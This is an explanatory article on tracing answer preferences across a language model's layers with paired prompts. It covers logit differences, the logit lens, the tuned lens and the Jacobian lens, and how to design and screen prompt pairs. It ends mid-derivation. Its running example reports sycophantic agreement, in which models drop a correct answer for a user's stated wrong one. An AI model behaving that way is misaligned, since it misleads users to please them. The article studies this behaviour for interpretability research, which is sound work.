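# Tracking Answer Preferences Across the Layers of a Language Model with Paired Prompts

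## How an answer preference can be measured at every layer

A language model computes each piece of its output in a stack of layers. Anyone with access to the model's internals can stop after any layer and estimate which of two answers the computation favours so far. Plotting these estimates against depth gives a curve called the preference trajectory. Researchers usually plot a curve for each of two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, and look for the depth where the curves diverge. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. It requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model, so most of the detailed evidence comes from models whose developers publish them. These models mostly have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the findings may not carry over to much larger ones.

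*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one that the user has stated. The model first answers a four-choice science question correctly, picking (D), helium. When the same question includes a sentence in which the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", the model picks (B), hydrogen. Both prompts end partway through the model's reply, at "I believe the answer is (", so the next thing the model produces is the letter. One of the models in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers. It receives nearly the same text in both cases but produces different letters, so the two runs must diverge somewhere in those layers.

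### From text to scores

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for exploring model internals. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and each position in the text keeps a vector of its own from the bottom of the stack to the top. A layer computes an update and adds it on:

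$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For example, a push towards (B) at layer 12 can last to the end, or a push the other way at layer 25 can cancel it.

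Each layer has two parts: a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately, and attention, which carries information between positions. A position can draw on itself and earlier positions, but not on later ones. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares what a model's internal vectors encode with its yes/no answers, reads those vectors at the last position of the prompt because that position has had access to every earlier token and the next token comes directly from that position's final vector. In the helium example, the last position holds the opening bracket, and the user's opinion appears earlier in the prompt. For the opinion to affect the letter, attention at one or more layers must carry its influence to the bracket, either directly or through positions in between.

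After the last layer the model turns the vector at that position into a prediction. A final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary, then gives each token a score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the whole stretch in one line, where LN is the normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding:

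$$y = \text{Softmax}(\text{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

### The preference between two answers

Write $h$ for the vector after normalisation, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the unembedding columns of two candidate answers. The logit of $a$ is the dot product $h \cdot w_a$, and likewise for $b$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$z_a - z_b = h \cdot w_a - h \cdot w_b = h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

So the preference between two answers is the extent to which $h$ points along one fixed direction, $w_a - w_b$. It is positive when $a$ is preferred and negative when $b$ is. Softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, so the logit difference also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as the reason for using the logit difference.

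A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the column for D be $(1.5, 1)$ and the column for B be $(1, -0.5)$, and suppose the plain prompt produces the vector $h = (2, 1)$. The logit of D is $1.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 4$ and the logit of B is $1 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, so D leads by 2.5. The shortcut gives the same difference, since $w_D - w_B = (0.5, 1.5)$ and its dot product with $h$ is $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$. D is about twelve times as likely as B, since $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$. Now suppose the added opinion changes the vector to $(2, -1)$. Its length and first coordinate are the same, but the dot product is now $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so B leads.

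In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to experiments that swap internal vectors between runs, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference more than any other measure. One reason is that it doesn't change when both answers' logits rise equally. Ignoring rescaling, adding $(3, -1)$ to the plain vector above raises both logits by 3.5, so D still leads by 2.5. In a real model, a component that only signals that a letter comes next might have this effect. Another reason is that the same change in logit difference can change the probabilities by very different amounts, depending on where it starts. With two options, moving the logit difference from 0 to 2 takes the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, whereas moving it from 4 to 6 takes it from 98.2% to 99.8%. A plot of probabilities can therefore jump sharply at a layer that changed the logit difference no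 more than its neighbours did.

A rise in the logit difference doesn't show whether the right answer's score rose or the other answer's score fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual scores. The difference also leaves out all other tokens. In an early layer, D may score well above B while an unrelated word scores higher than both.

Without normalisation, a token's final logit would be a plain sum with one term for each layer's output, which is how *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes it, and each layer would move the preference by a fixed amount. With normalisation, when a layer adds a large vector in an irrelevant direction, rescaling shrinks everything else. For example, the plain vector plus $(3, -1)$ is $(5, 0)$. Scaled back to its old length, it gives D a lead of about 1.1 instead of 2.5, although the added vector does not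 itself favour either answer. Rescaling cannot flip the sign of the preference, so the sign of a preference trajectory is safer to interpret than its height.

### Asking for the answer early

Normally the final normalisation and the unembedding run once, after the last layer. But the vector has the same number of entries at every depth, so a researcher can apply the same two steps to a vector from a middle layer. The blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called the method the logit lens. The very early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses improved in later layers and often came close to the final prediction long before the last of the 48 layers. One exception was a passage that repeated the words "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared only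 in the very last layers, even though the text already contained the pattern to copy.

In principle, each layer could rotate the vector arbitrarily before doing anything else. The network would compute exactly the same outputs, but the lens would show garbage. According to the post that raises this problem, the lens can work because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the vectors in the same coordinates throughout, and because training favours many small changes over a few large ones. Trained networks only tend to behave this way, and the lens does fail on some models and in some layers. The post also cautions that the lens shows only part of what the vectors contain.

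After the post, it became common to ask what a model would output if it stopped early. Lincroft and colleagues explain the lens to beginners in almost those words. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ask the same question at each layer, using pairs of prompts with and without a user's opinion. Comparing two candidate answers takes one dot product per layer, and the resulting numbers form the preference trajectory.

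### Why one prompt is not enough

Suppose the plain helium prompt gives a curve that favours D over B from layer 10 onwards. The model may have retrieved "helium" by then and matched it to its letter. Or the readout may put D above B at layer 10 for every question in this format, because the vectors at that depth happen to share a component that points towards D. We can't distinguish between these explanations using a single curve.

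The normalised vector at some layer can be written as $c + q$, where $c$ is the part that every prompt in this format produces and $q$ is the part that comes from this particular question. With $d = w_D - w_B$, the height of the curve at that layer is $c \cdot d + q \cdot d$. The first term is a bias of the readout and the second comes from the content of the question, but the curve shows only their sum. The prompt with the opinion gives $c + q + o$, where $o$ is whatever the added sentence changed. Subtracting the first curve from the second cancels $c \cdot d$ and $q \cdot d$, leaving $o \cdot d$.

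The contents of $o$ depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre isolates how the model handles the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian isolates the language and may leave the model's recall of the fact unchanged. Anything the two prompts share drops out of $o$, even if it is very important for getting the answer right. In the helium pair, $o$ reflects more than the opinion, because the added sentence also makes the prompt longer and contains the letter B.

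### Readable, effective, settled

It is tempting to look at two diverging curves and ask when the model decided. That runs together three questions with different answers:

- When does the answer become readable, so that some procedure can recover it from the vector?
- When does it become causally effective, so that changing the vector changes the output?
- When can it no longer change, whatever the remaining layers do?

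Information can be readable from a model's internal vectors without having a demonstrable effect on its answers. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on internal vectors, could recover the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint at every model size. Xun then pushed the vectors along the direction the probe used. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, this changed the answer score no more than random pushes of the same size did. The study compared checkpoints rather than layers, but it also undermines the inference that a model uses whatever a probe can read at a given layer.

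Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a similar gap inside the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3. Probes recovered the carry digits of an addition problem at every layer. But when Dalton swapped layer-27 vectors between the two problems in each of 64 pairs with opposite carries, the model never produced the complete answer that the changed carry implied. Neither result proves that the model doesn't use the information. As Dalton acknowledges, the swap may have targeted the wrong place, or the model may store the carry in a form that one swap cannot change. Stronger evidence comes from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), which reports that in very small transformers trained on nested brackets, nesting depth is decodable from the vectors but not causally necessary.

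An opinion can also influence the answer before the logit lens shows any sign of it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens shows no clear preference between helium and hydrogen type answers until after layer 16. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the last position's vector in the opinion run with the one from the plain run, the original answer began to come back from about layer 12. Judging from the curves alone would therefore place the start of the opinion's influence several layers too late.

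A readable answer may not be final, because a later layer can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The readout can also pick up something other than the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned in writing about several candidates. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could recover that name 97% of the time. A probe of the same design recovered the eventual answer 22% of the time, against about 19% by chance. In another setup, with a different model, task and probe, the eventual answer was the easier one to read, so this does not always happen. The helium prompts mostly avoid the problem because the next token is the answer.

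The clearest definition of "settled" comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. They track the log-odds between "yes" and "no" while a model writes, and place commitment at the first point where the favoured answer matches the eventual one, leads by at least 2 in log-odds (about 88% to 12%), and does not flip again before the answer appears. They apply this definition to written tokens, but it also works for layers. It can only be applied once the whole run is available, and it shows that the preference did not change afterwards, not that it could not have changed. Testing the stronger claim requires pushing the vector towards the other answer at that depth and checking whether the output follows. Zhang and colleagues tried this, which moved the log-odds but did not reliably flip the answers the model went on to write.

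## How the paired prompts are built

The gap between two preference curves is only as informative as the difference between the two prompts. Building a pair takes five steps: choose the variable to change, write a prompt for each value, pick the tokens that stand for the two answers, align the prompts token by token, and decide which items to keep. The indirect object identification task is a good example to follow. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used it to analyze the internals of the 12-layer model GPT-2 small.

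A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is the right next word and "John" is the natural mistake. The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from a list of 20, using only single-token words. Across 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time.

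The comparison prompts use three unrelated names, so the grammar stays the same but no name is the obvious answer. Every ordinary prompt repeats a name, and that repetition is the clue to the answer. Comparing ordinary prompts with one another would have cancelled it out.

The repeated name supplies two clues: which name it is and where it first appeared. To separate them, the researchers altered the prompts in different ways and copied the output of four attention heads (the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention) from each altered prompt into the original run. Reversing the order of the first two names changes only the position clue, and this edit reduced the lead of "Mary" from 3.55 to −0.99. Using random new names in the same arrangement scrambles only the name clue, and this reduced the lead only to 2.45. The simplest edit, in which Mary instead of John gives the drink,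 inverts both clues. It reduced the lead to −3.16, but that result alone doesn't show how much each clue contributes.

### Five kinds of pair

The simplest edit **flips the correct answer**. Each candidate is correct in one of the two prompts, so a readout that favours "Mary" whatever the prompt is easy to recognise. However, as noted above, a small edit to the text can change several things that the model could use. Label swaps, in which Chen and colleagues exchange the letters of two options, also flip the correct answer.

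Pairs with **added social pressure** keep the correct answer the same. Wang, Li and colleagues put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, picking one of the three wrong options at random. Any movement towards B is then an effect of the added sentence. That sentence contains a speaker, a claim and the letter B, and this pair can't separate their effects. Changing "I believe" to "They believe" isolates the effect of the speaker much better, since the claim and the letter stay the same. The third-person version consistently produced less agreement. Having users describe themselves as beginners or experts changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Neither comparison measures the effect of merely mentioning B, because B appears in every version. Chen and colleagues addressed this by having the user describe the wrong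 option without its letter or any of its content words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

A third design contrasts **correct with false worked examples**. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 solved classification problems followed by a new one. They labelled every example correctly in one version and shifted the labels by a fixed rule in the other, so that, for instance, every plant became a "sport" and every sport an "animal". Comparing the two can show how a consistently misleading context affects the answer, but not which example was responsible, since the prompts differ in up to 40 places, or whether the effect comes from the false rule or just from unreliable labels. They therefore added a version with random labels. With 40 examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28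 points lower with shifted labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. This comparison is still imperfect because some random labels are correct by chance.

Researchers can also compare **questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't**. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) did this with capital cities in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much bigger and comes to mind first. The capital of France is Paris, and few people would be tempted by the wrong candidate, Marseille. The 42 items with a tempting rival and the 20 without are different questions rather than two versions of one prompt. The groups may therefore also differ in how familiar the places are or how their names split into tokens, and averaging doesn't remove such a difference if it is correlated with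 having a tempting rival.

Another set in the same study comes closer to a true pair because its two prompts differ by only one word. One prompt starts with "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother" and the other with "The carpenter is somebody's grandfather". Both then continue with "The carpenter is a", and the candidate answers are "woman" and "man". However, the correct answer also changes between the prompts, so a readout that always leans towards "man" would look like stereotyping unless the set also includes professions with the opposite stereotype.

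The last kind of pair is **two phrasings of the same question**. The gap between their curves shows how far wording alone can move them, which gives a baseline for the other kinds of pair. If a paraphrase moves the curve by 2, an opinion that moves it by 2 isn't remarkable. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) wrote each question in ten forms, including a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a yes/no question and a request for structured data. For the rubber object that hockey players hit, the right answer is "puck" and the false one is "ball". But neither word comes next in a yes/no version, so its curve isn't comparable with the others. A gap between two phrasings also doesn't show which feature of the wording caused it.

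### Choosing the answer tokens

A readout at the end of the prompt scores candidates for the next token, so each answer has to be represented by one token. One-token names make this easy, and so do the letters A to D if the model's next token is in fact a letter.

A model's first token often doesn't match the answer it goes on to write, particularly in models trained to chat. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model may open with a phrase like "I believe", in which case the letter scores at that position have little to do with its eventual choice. Or it may write "A possible answer could be C", and the scoring counts the article "A" as option A. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that Gemma-7B's chat version scored 30.2% when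 judged by its first token and 50.8% when judged by what it wrote. For a Mistral model, the two scores were nearly equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) found the same kind of mismatch, and also that first-token scores depend more on the prompt's format than scores based on the written answer do.

One common remedy is to write the beginning of the model's reply into the prompt, as in the helium example. The other is to use base models, which have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hu and colleagues chose base models for this reason.

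Spaces cause a less obvious problem, because most tokenizers treat "B" and "B" with a space in front as different tokens. After an opening bracket the model will normally produce the bare letter, but after "Answer:" it may produce the one with the space. A researcher who looks up the wrong token gets a plausible curve for something the model would not have written. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two choices on MMLU. Putting the space in the same token as the letter raised accuracy in every model tested, significantly in all but two, even though the list of options in the prompt used the other token. It also improved the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy by a factor of up to four.

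Longer answers force a choice between scoring the first token and scoring the whole answer. Churina and colleagues did both. They continued the training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text that repeated false facts, and tracked how the preference between a true and a false answer changed. Their comparison therefore runs the same prompt through different stages of training. For the finished output they used the whole answer:

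$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the true answer and $y^-$ the false one. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The layer-by-layer curves use only the logit difference between the two answers' first tokens, on the grounds that the first token determines which answer the model gives.

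The first-token and whole-answer scores can rank two answers differently. Suppose "Paris" is one token with probability 0.3, while "Marseille" splits into "Mars", with probability 0.4, and "eille", which follows "Mars" half of the time. Marseille scores higher on the first token, 0.4 to 0.3, but Paris scores higher on the whole answer, 0.3 to 0.2, because "Mars" can also begin other words. Churina and colleagues write that summing over all the tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable, but longer answers still tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies in another probability below one.

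They report that for the few answers longer than one token, the first token and the whole answer agreed. This is hard to accept without a check, because some pairs of candidate answers may share a first token. For example, the candidates for the end of the First World War are 1918 and 1922, and those for the atomic number of gold are 79 and 78. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, both candidates in each pair start with the same token, so their first-token difference is exactly zero at every layer, whatever the model has learned. Such items pull the average curve towards zero.

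The main result is probably too large to depend on a few such items. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the average logit difference over 52 questions stayed near zero through the middle of the network. It then dropped to about −7.3 at the last layer when the extra training text contained only false versions. It ended at −1.5 when half the text was false, and stayed positive, at 3 to 4, when a tenth was false. Individual questions varied a lot. The preference for "zebra" over "okapi" reversed as early as layer 9, while "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until about layer 26.

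Chen and colleagues discarded free-form trivia questions whose two answers start with the same token. Another option is to keep the question, add the shared part to the prompt, and compare the first tokens that differ. For the answers 1918 and 1922, the prompt would end with "19" and the comparison would be between "1" and "2". However, the comparison would then measure the model's preference between two endings after it has been given the beginning.

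### Lining up the prompts

If the prompts have the same number of tokens, every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Researchers need this to compare or swap vectors at any position except the last. Replacing the four-token "Colosseum" with a one-token landmark would move every later word three positions earlier, so position 7 would hold different words in the two runs.

Prompts of equal length can still have different kinds of words at the same position. In some of the indirect object templates the names come near the start, and in one the place comes first. Averaging over all templates at the fifth position, for example, would mix names with verbs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues therefore averaged only over prompts from the same template.

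When one prompt in a pair contains added text, researchers usually add filler to the other to equalise their lengths. In the indirect object study, the researchers suspected that mentioning Mary a second time would make the model favour the wrong name, so they inserted "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Any inserted sentence might have had this effect, but when the sentence was about John, the error rate was 0.4%, so the cause was the repeated mention of Mary.

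Studies of opinions seldom have such a filler. The plain prompt is shorter, so the two prompts line up only in their shared closing words, counting back from the end. This is good enough for reading the last position, although the vector there can draw on more text in one run than in the other. How much this matters probably depends on the task. In one test, Wang, Variengien and colleagues copied the output of those four attention heads from prompts with longer openings, keeping the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

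### Which items to keep

Researchers rarely analyse every pair they write. They usually start by dropping questions that the model gets wrong without pressure, because if the model doesn't know that the answer is helium, its response to a prompt with an opinion can't show knowledge being overridden. Many studies also keep only the items on which the manipulation works. Chen and colleagues apply four screens to 2,476 questions, and the last keeps only those on which a wrong opinion changes the answer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) analyses gender bias using only examples on which the model gives the biased, wrong answer.

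Averaging only the questions where an opinion reverses the model's preference shows the effect more clearly. Suppose an opinion lowers the right answer's lead from 2 to −2 on 30 of 100 questions and from 5 to 4 on the other 70. Averaged over all 100, the lead falls from 4.1 to 2.2 but stays positive. Averaged over just the 30, the curves with and without the opinion end on opposite sides of zero, and the layer where they separate is much easier to see.

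But the 30 questions in this example are not typical. The model was least sure about them to begin with, and the effect on them is four times as large. The screen also guarantees the opposite signs at the last layer, so they aren't a finding. Among the questions that passed the first three screens of Chen and colleagues, a wrong opinion changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer on 32.8%. A question counted if any of its three wrong options changed the answer, and the analysis then used the option with the strongest effect. The resulting curves therefore describe only the third of the questions on which the model was easiest to sway, each paired with its most persuasive wrong opinion.

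Screening also changes the reported rates of agreement. Wang, Li and colleagues found that models agreed with the user's wrong opinion at least 46.6% of the time. Their seven models included the same Llama. They chose the wrong option at random, which should have made agreement rarer. The most likely reason their figure is higher is that they counted all questions, including those the model didn't know and might have answered wrongly anyway, though the wording of the prompts also differed.

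A strict screen can also leave too few examples to study. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Gemma-2-9B changed its answer on 0.8% of the screened questions. That left 12 usable examples, so Chen and colleagues dropped the analysis.

The best check is to rerun the analysis without the screen. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of a model's behaviour against experiments with edited prompts, did this for a filter that had removed between a third and two thirds of the cases. The main results held, though performance was a few points lower on one of the tests. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how four models distinguish living from non-living things, used a weaker check. Each model had its own set of retained prompt pairs, so the study repeated its search for internal connections on the 3,076 pairs that all four had retained.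 For one Qwen model, 8,594 of the 8,836 connections found this way had also turned up in the original search. The result is therefore unlikely to come from pairs that happened to favour each model. But the shared pairs had also passed the screen, so this check doesn't show whether the result holds for pairs that failed it.

Comparing only two candidates is also a kind of screening, because it leaves out every other word. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model on the indirect object task. The two figures may come from somewhat different prompts, but a likely reason for the gap is that the model sometimes gives a word such as "the" a higher probability than either name.

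### A negation study from start to finish

Keeping the failures can be useful, as a study of the word "not" shows. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts of the form "X that is not Y is Z". One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with the candidate answers "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second. The first prompt includes "indeed" because simply deleting "not" would shift every later word. "Indeed" isn't perfectly neutral, since it adds emphasis.

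The researchers wrote 81 questions by hand, had GPT-4 extend the set to 162, and put each question into four sentence patterns, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. When two answers began with the same token, the researchers compared the first tokens that differed. They measured accuracy and sensitivity in six base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer has the higher logit. Sensitivity is the share of pairs on which "not" moves the logit difference towards "dog", whether or not "dog" ends up ahead. If the logit for "dog" is 6 below the logit for "frog" after "indeed" and 1 below it after "not", the model gets the "not" prompt wrong, but the pair still counts towards sensitivity.

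| Model | Accuracy with "indeed" (%) | Accuracy with "not" (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

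The sensitivity shows that the "not" affects the models almost every time, but about half of the time the effect is too weak to overcome their preference for "frog". Their accuracy is therefore near 50% even though they aren't guessing. A screen that kept only correctly answered pairs would have hidden this.

Thousands of animals aren't amphibians, so "dog" is only one of many possible answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with several answers on each side and averaged their logits. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 points but remained far below accuracy on the other prompts. They also replaced the candidate answers with random tokens 500 times, which almost never produced as large an average shift.

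The last column of the table comes from an intervention that stops information from moving between positions. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers allowed each position to attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no content. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. Attention in the later layers was evidently shifting the answer back towards "frog". The logit lens gave a similar result. In Mistral, its accuracy was 61.6% at layer 17 of 32, compared with 45.2% for the finished output. For both methods, the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the results for all layers, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

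They then looked for where the model computes the negation. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 raised it. When read with the logit lens, the attention outputs of the earlier of these layers promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". The model thus seems to build a representation of the opposite, in addition to suppressing the word it should avoid. A language model acting as annotator found promoted words of this kind for more than 80% of prompts, and found suppressed words related to the negated concept for more than 30%. However, the annotator looked at the top ten words in each of nine layers, which gave it 90 chances per prompt to find a match, so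 the 80% is weaker evidence than it seems. The causal tests are stronger evidence, though they cover only explicit markers such as "not" and leave out words like "unhappy" or "seldom".

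## How a preference is read from a middle layer

The logit lens reads a middle-layer vector as if the remaining layers did not exist. Other readouts are designed to account for those layers and can produce different curves for the same pair of prompts. Writing out the remaining layers' contribution makes these differences easier to follow.

### What the logit lens leaves out

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus the outputs of all later layers. With $d = w_a - w_b$ as before, the model's final preference for answer $a$ over answer $b$ is

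$$z_a - z_b = d \cdot \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)$$

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) obtain the logit lens by setting the sum of the later layers' updates to zero, which leaves $d \cdot \text{norm}(h_\ell)$. The lens is therefore exact at the last layer, where no updates remain, but at earlier layers it omits whatever the later layers add.

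Those additions matter even if they are the same for every prompt. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $d$ was $(0.5, 1.5)$, and the final vectors were $(2, 1)$ for the plain helium prompt and $(2, -1)$ for the prompt with the opinion. Suppose the later layers added $(2, 1.5)$ in both runs. The vectors at layer $\ell$ were therefore $(0, -0.5)$ and $(0, -2.5)$. Ignoring rescaling, D trails B under the logit lens by 0.75 in the plain run and by 3.75 in the other, so B seems to lead in both, although the plain run ends with D ahead by 2.5. But the gap between the runs is 3 at both depths. Leaving out an addition that is the same in both runs therefore contributes to the readout bias that cancels between paired prompts.

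Pairing doesn't help if the later layers change the coordinates. Suppose they swap the two entries of every vector. If the first prompt gives $(1, -1)$ at layer $\ell$, the lens shows B ahead by 1, but the swap turns the vector into $(-1, 1)$, which puts D ahead by 1. If the second prompt gives $(-1, 1)$ at layer $\ell$, the lens shows D ahead by 1, but B is ahead by 1 after the swap. The lens therefore gives the difference between the two prompts the wrong sign.

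Belrose and colleagues found signs of both problems. To measure the constant error, they averaged each token's probability over many positions in ordinary text, for both the lens and the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A difference of 4 bits means that the lens gives the final layer's likely tokens, on (geometric) average, a sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them. For comparison, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. This predictable error is one reason not to treat a logit-lens curve as a belief that the model revises layer by layer.

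In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. On the helium prompts, such a lens would rank the opening bracket first. The logit difference between D and B could still be computed at those layers, but the plotted curve would not show that neither letter was near the top.

Comparing layers provides evidence that the coordinates change. For each layer of Pythia 12B, the researchers computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the vector varies and which entries vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, a pattern called representational drift. Two entries with enormous variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them.

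These results show that the lens can work on one model and fail badly on another, so it needs to be checked on each new model. They are from 2023 and concern models that few people would now choose to study, so they don't establish that the lens is equally bad on a recent Llama or Qwen model.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens addresses each problem with a learned correction:

$$d \cdot \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

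The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. In the first example above, $b_\ell = (2, 1.5)$ would correct the curve. In the second, $A_\ell$ would swap the two entries.

Fitting the lens requires ordinary text and the model's own predictions, but no answer labels. Belrose and colleagues started with a correction that changes nothing, then adjusted it to minimise the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the lens's distribution over the whole vocabulary and the model's final one. They used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For a model with 4,096 entries per vector, each layer's matrix has about 17 million numbers to learn. A lens often works on a fine-tuned version of the same model without retraining, which helps when comparing a base model with its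 chat version. When they moved a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, the mismatch with the final output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the final output much better. The directions that most influenced its readings also tended to influence the model's output when the researchers removed them from the vectors.

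The tuned lens's main failure also comes from its training objective. The lens is trained to predict the final answer by any route, so the vector it reads need not contain the answer, only something that usually goes with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in Anthropic's large commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to arrive at "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. A study that uses the lens to find the layer where an answer settles could therefore pick a layer that is far too early.

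They also found that in the first third of the network the matrix $A_\ell$ had almost no effect. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. An early lead for D on a tuned-lens curve may therefore come from this constant rather than from the prompt. Like other constant biases, $b_\ell$ largely cancels between paired prompts, although normalisation can still change the size of the gap.

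### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what a middle-layer vector does to the output rather than what it predicts. Suppose we nudge the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. The remaining layers pass the nudge on, and the final vector at position $t'$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

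The matrix in front of $\delta$ is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each entry of one vector responds to each entry of another. Position $t'$ can be the same as $t$ or any later one, since attention carries information forward. The Jacobian is different for every prompt and every pair of positions, so the J-lens uses the average:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{t \le t'}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

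Here $N$ is the number of Jacobians in the sum. The preference between two answers is then $d \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$.

For a single position, differentiating the sum from the start of this section gives

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

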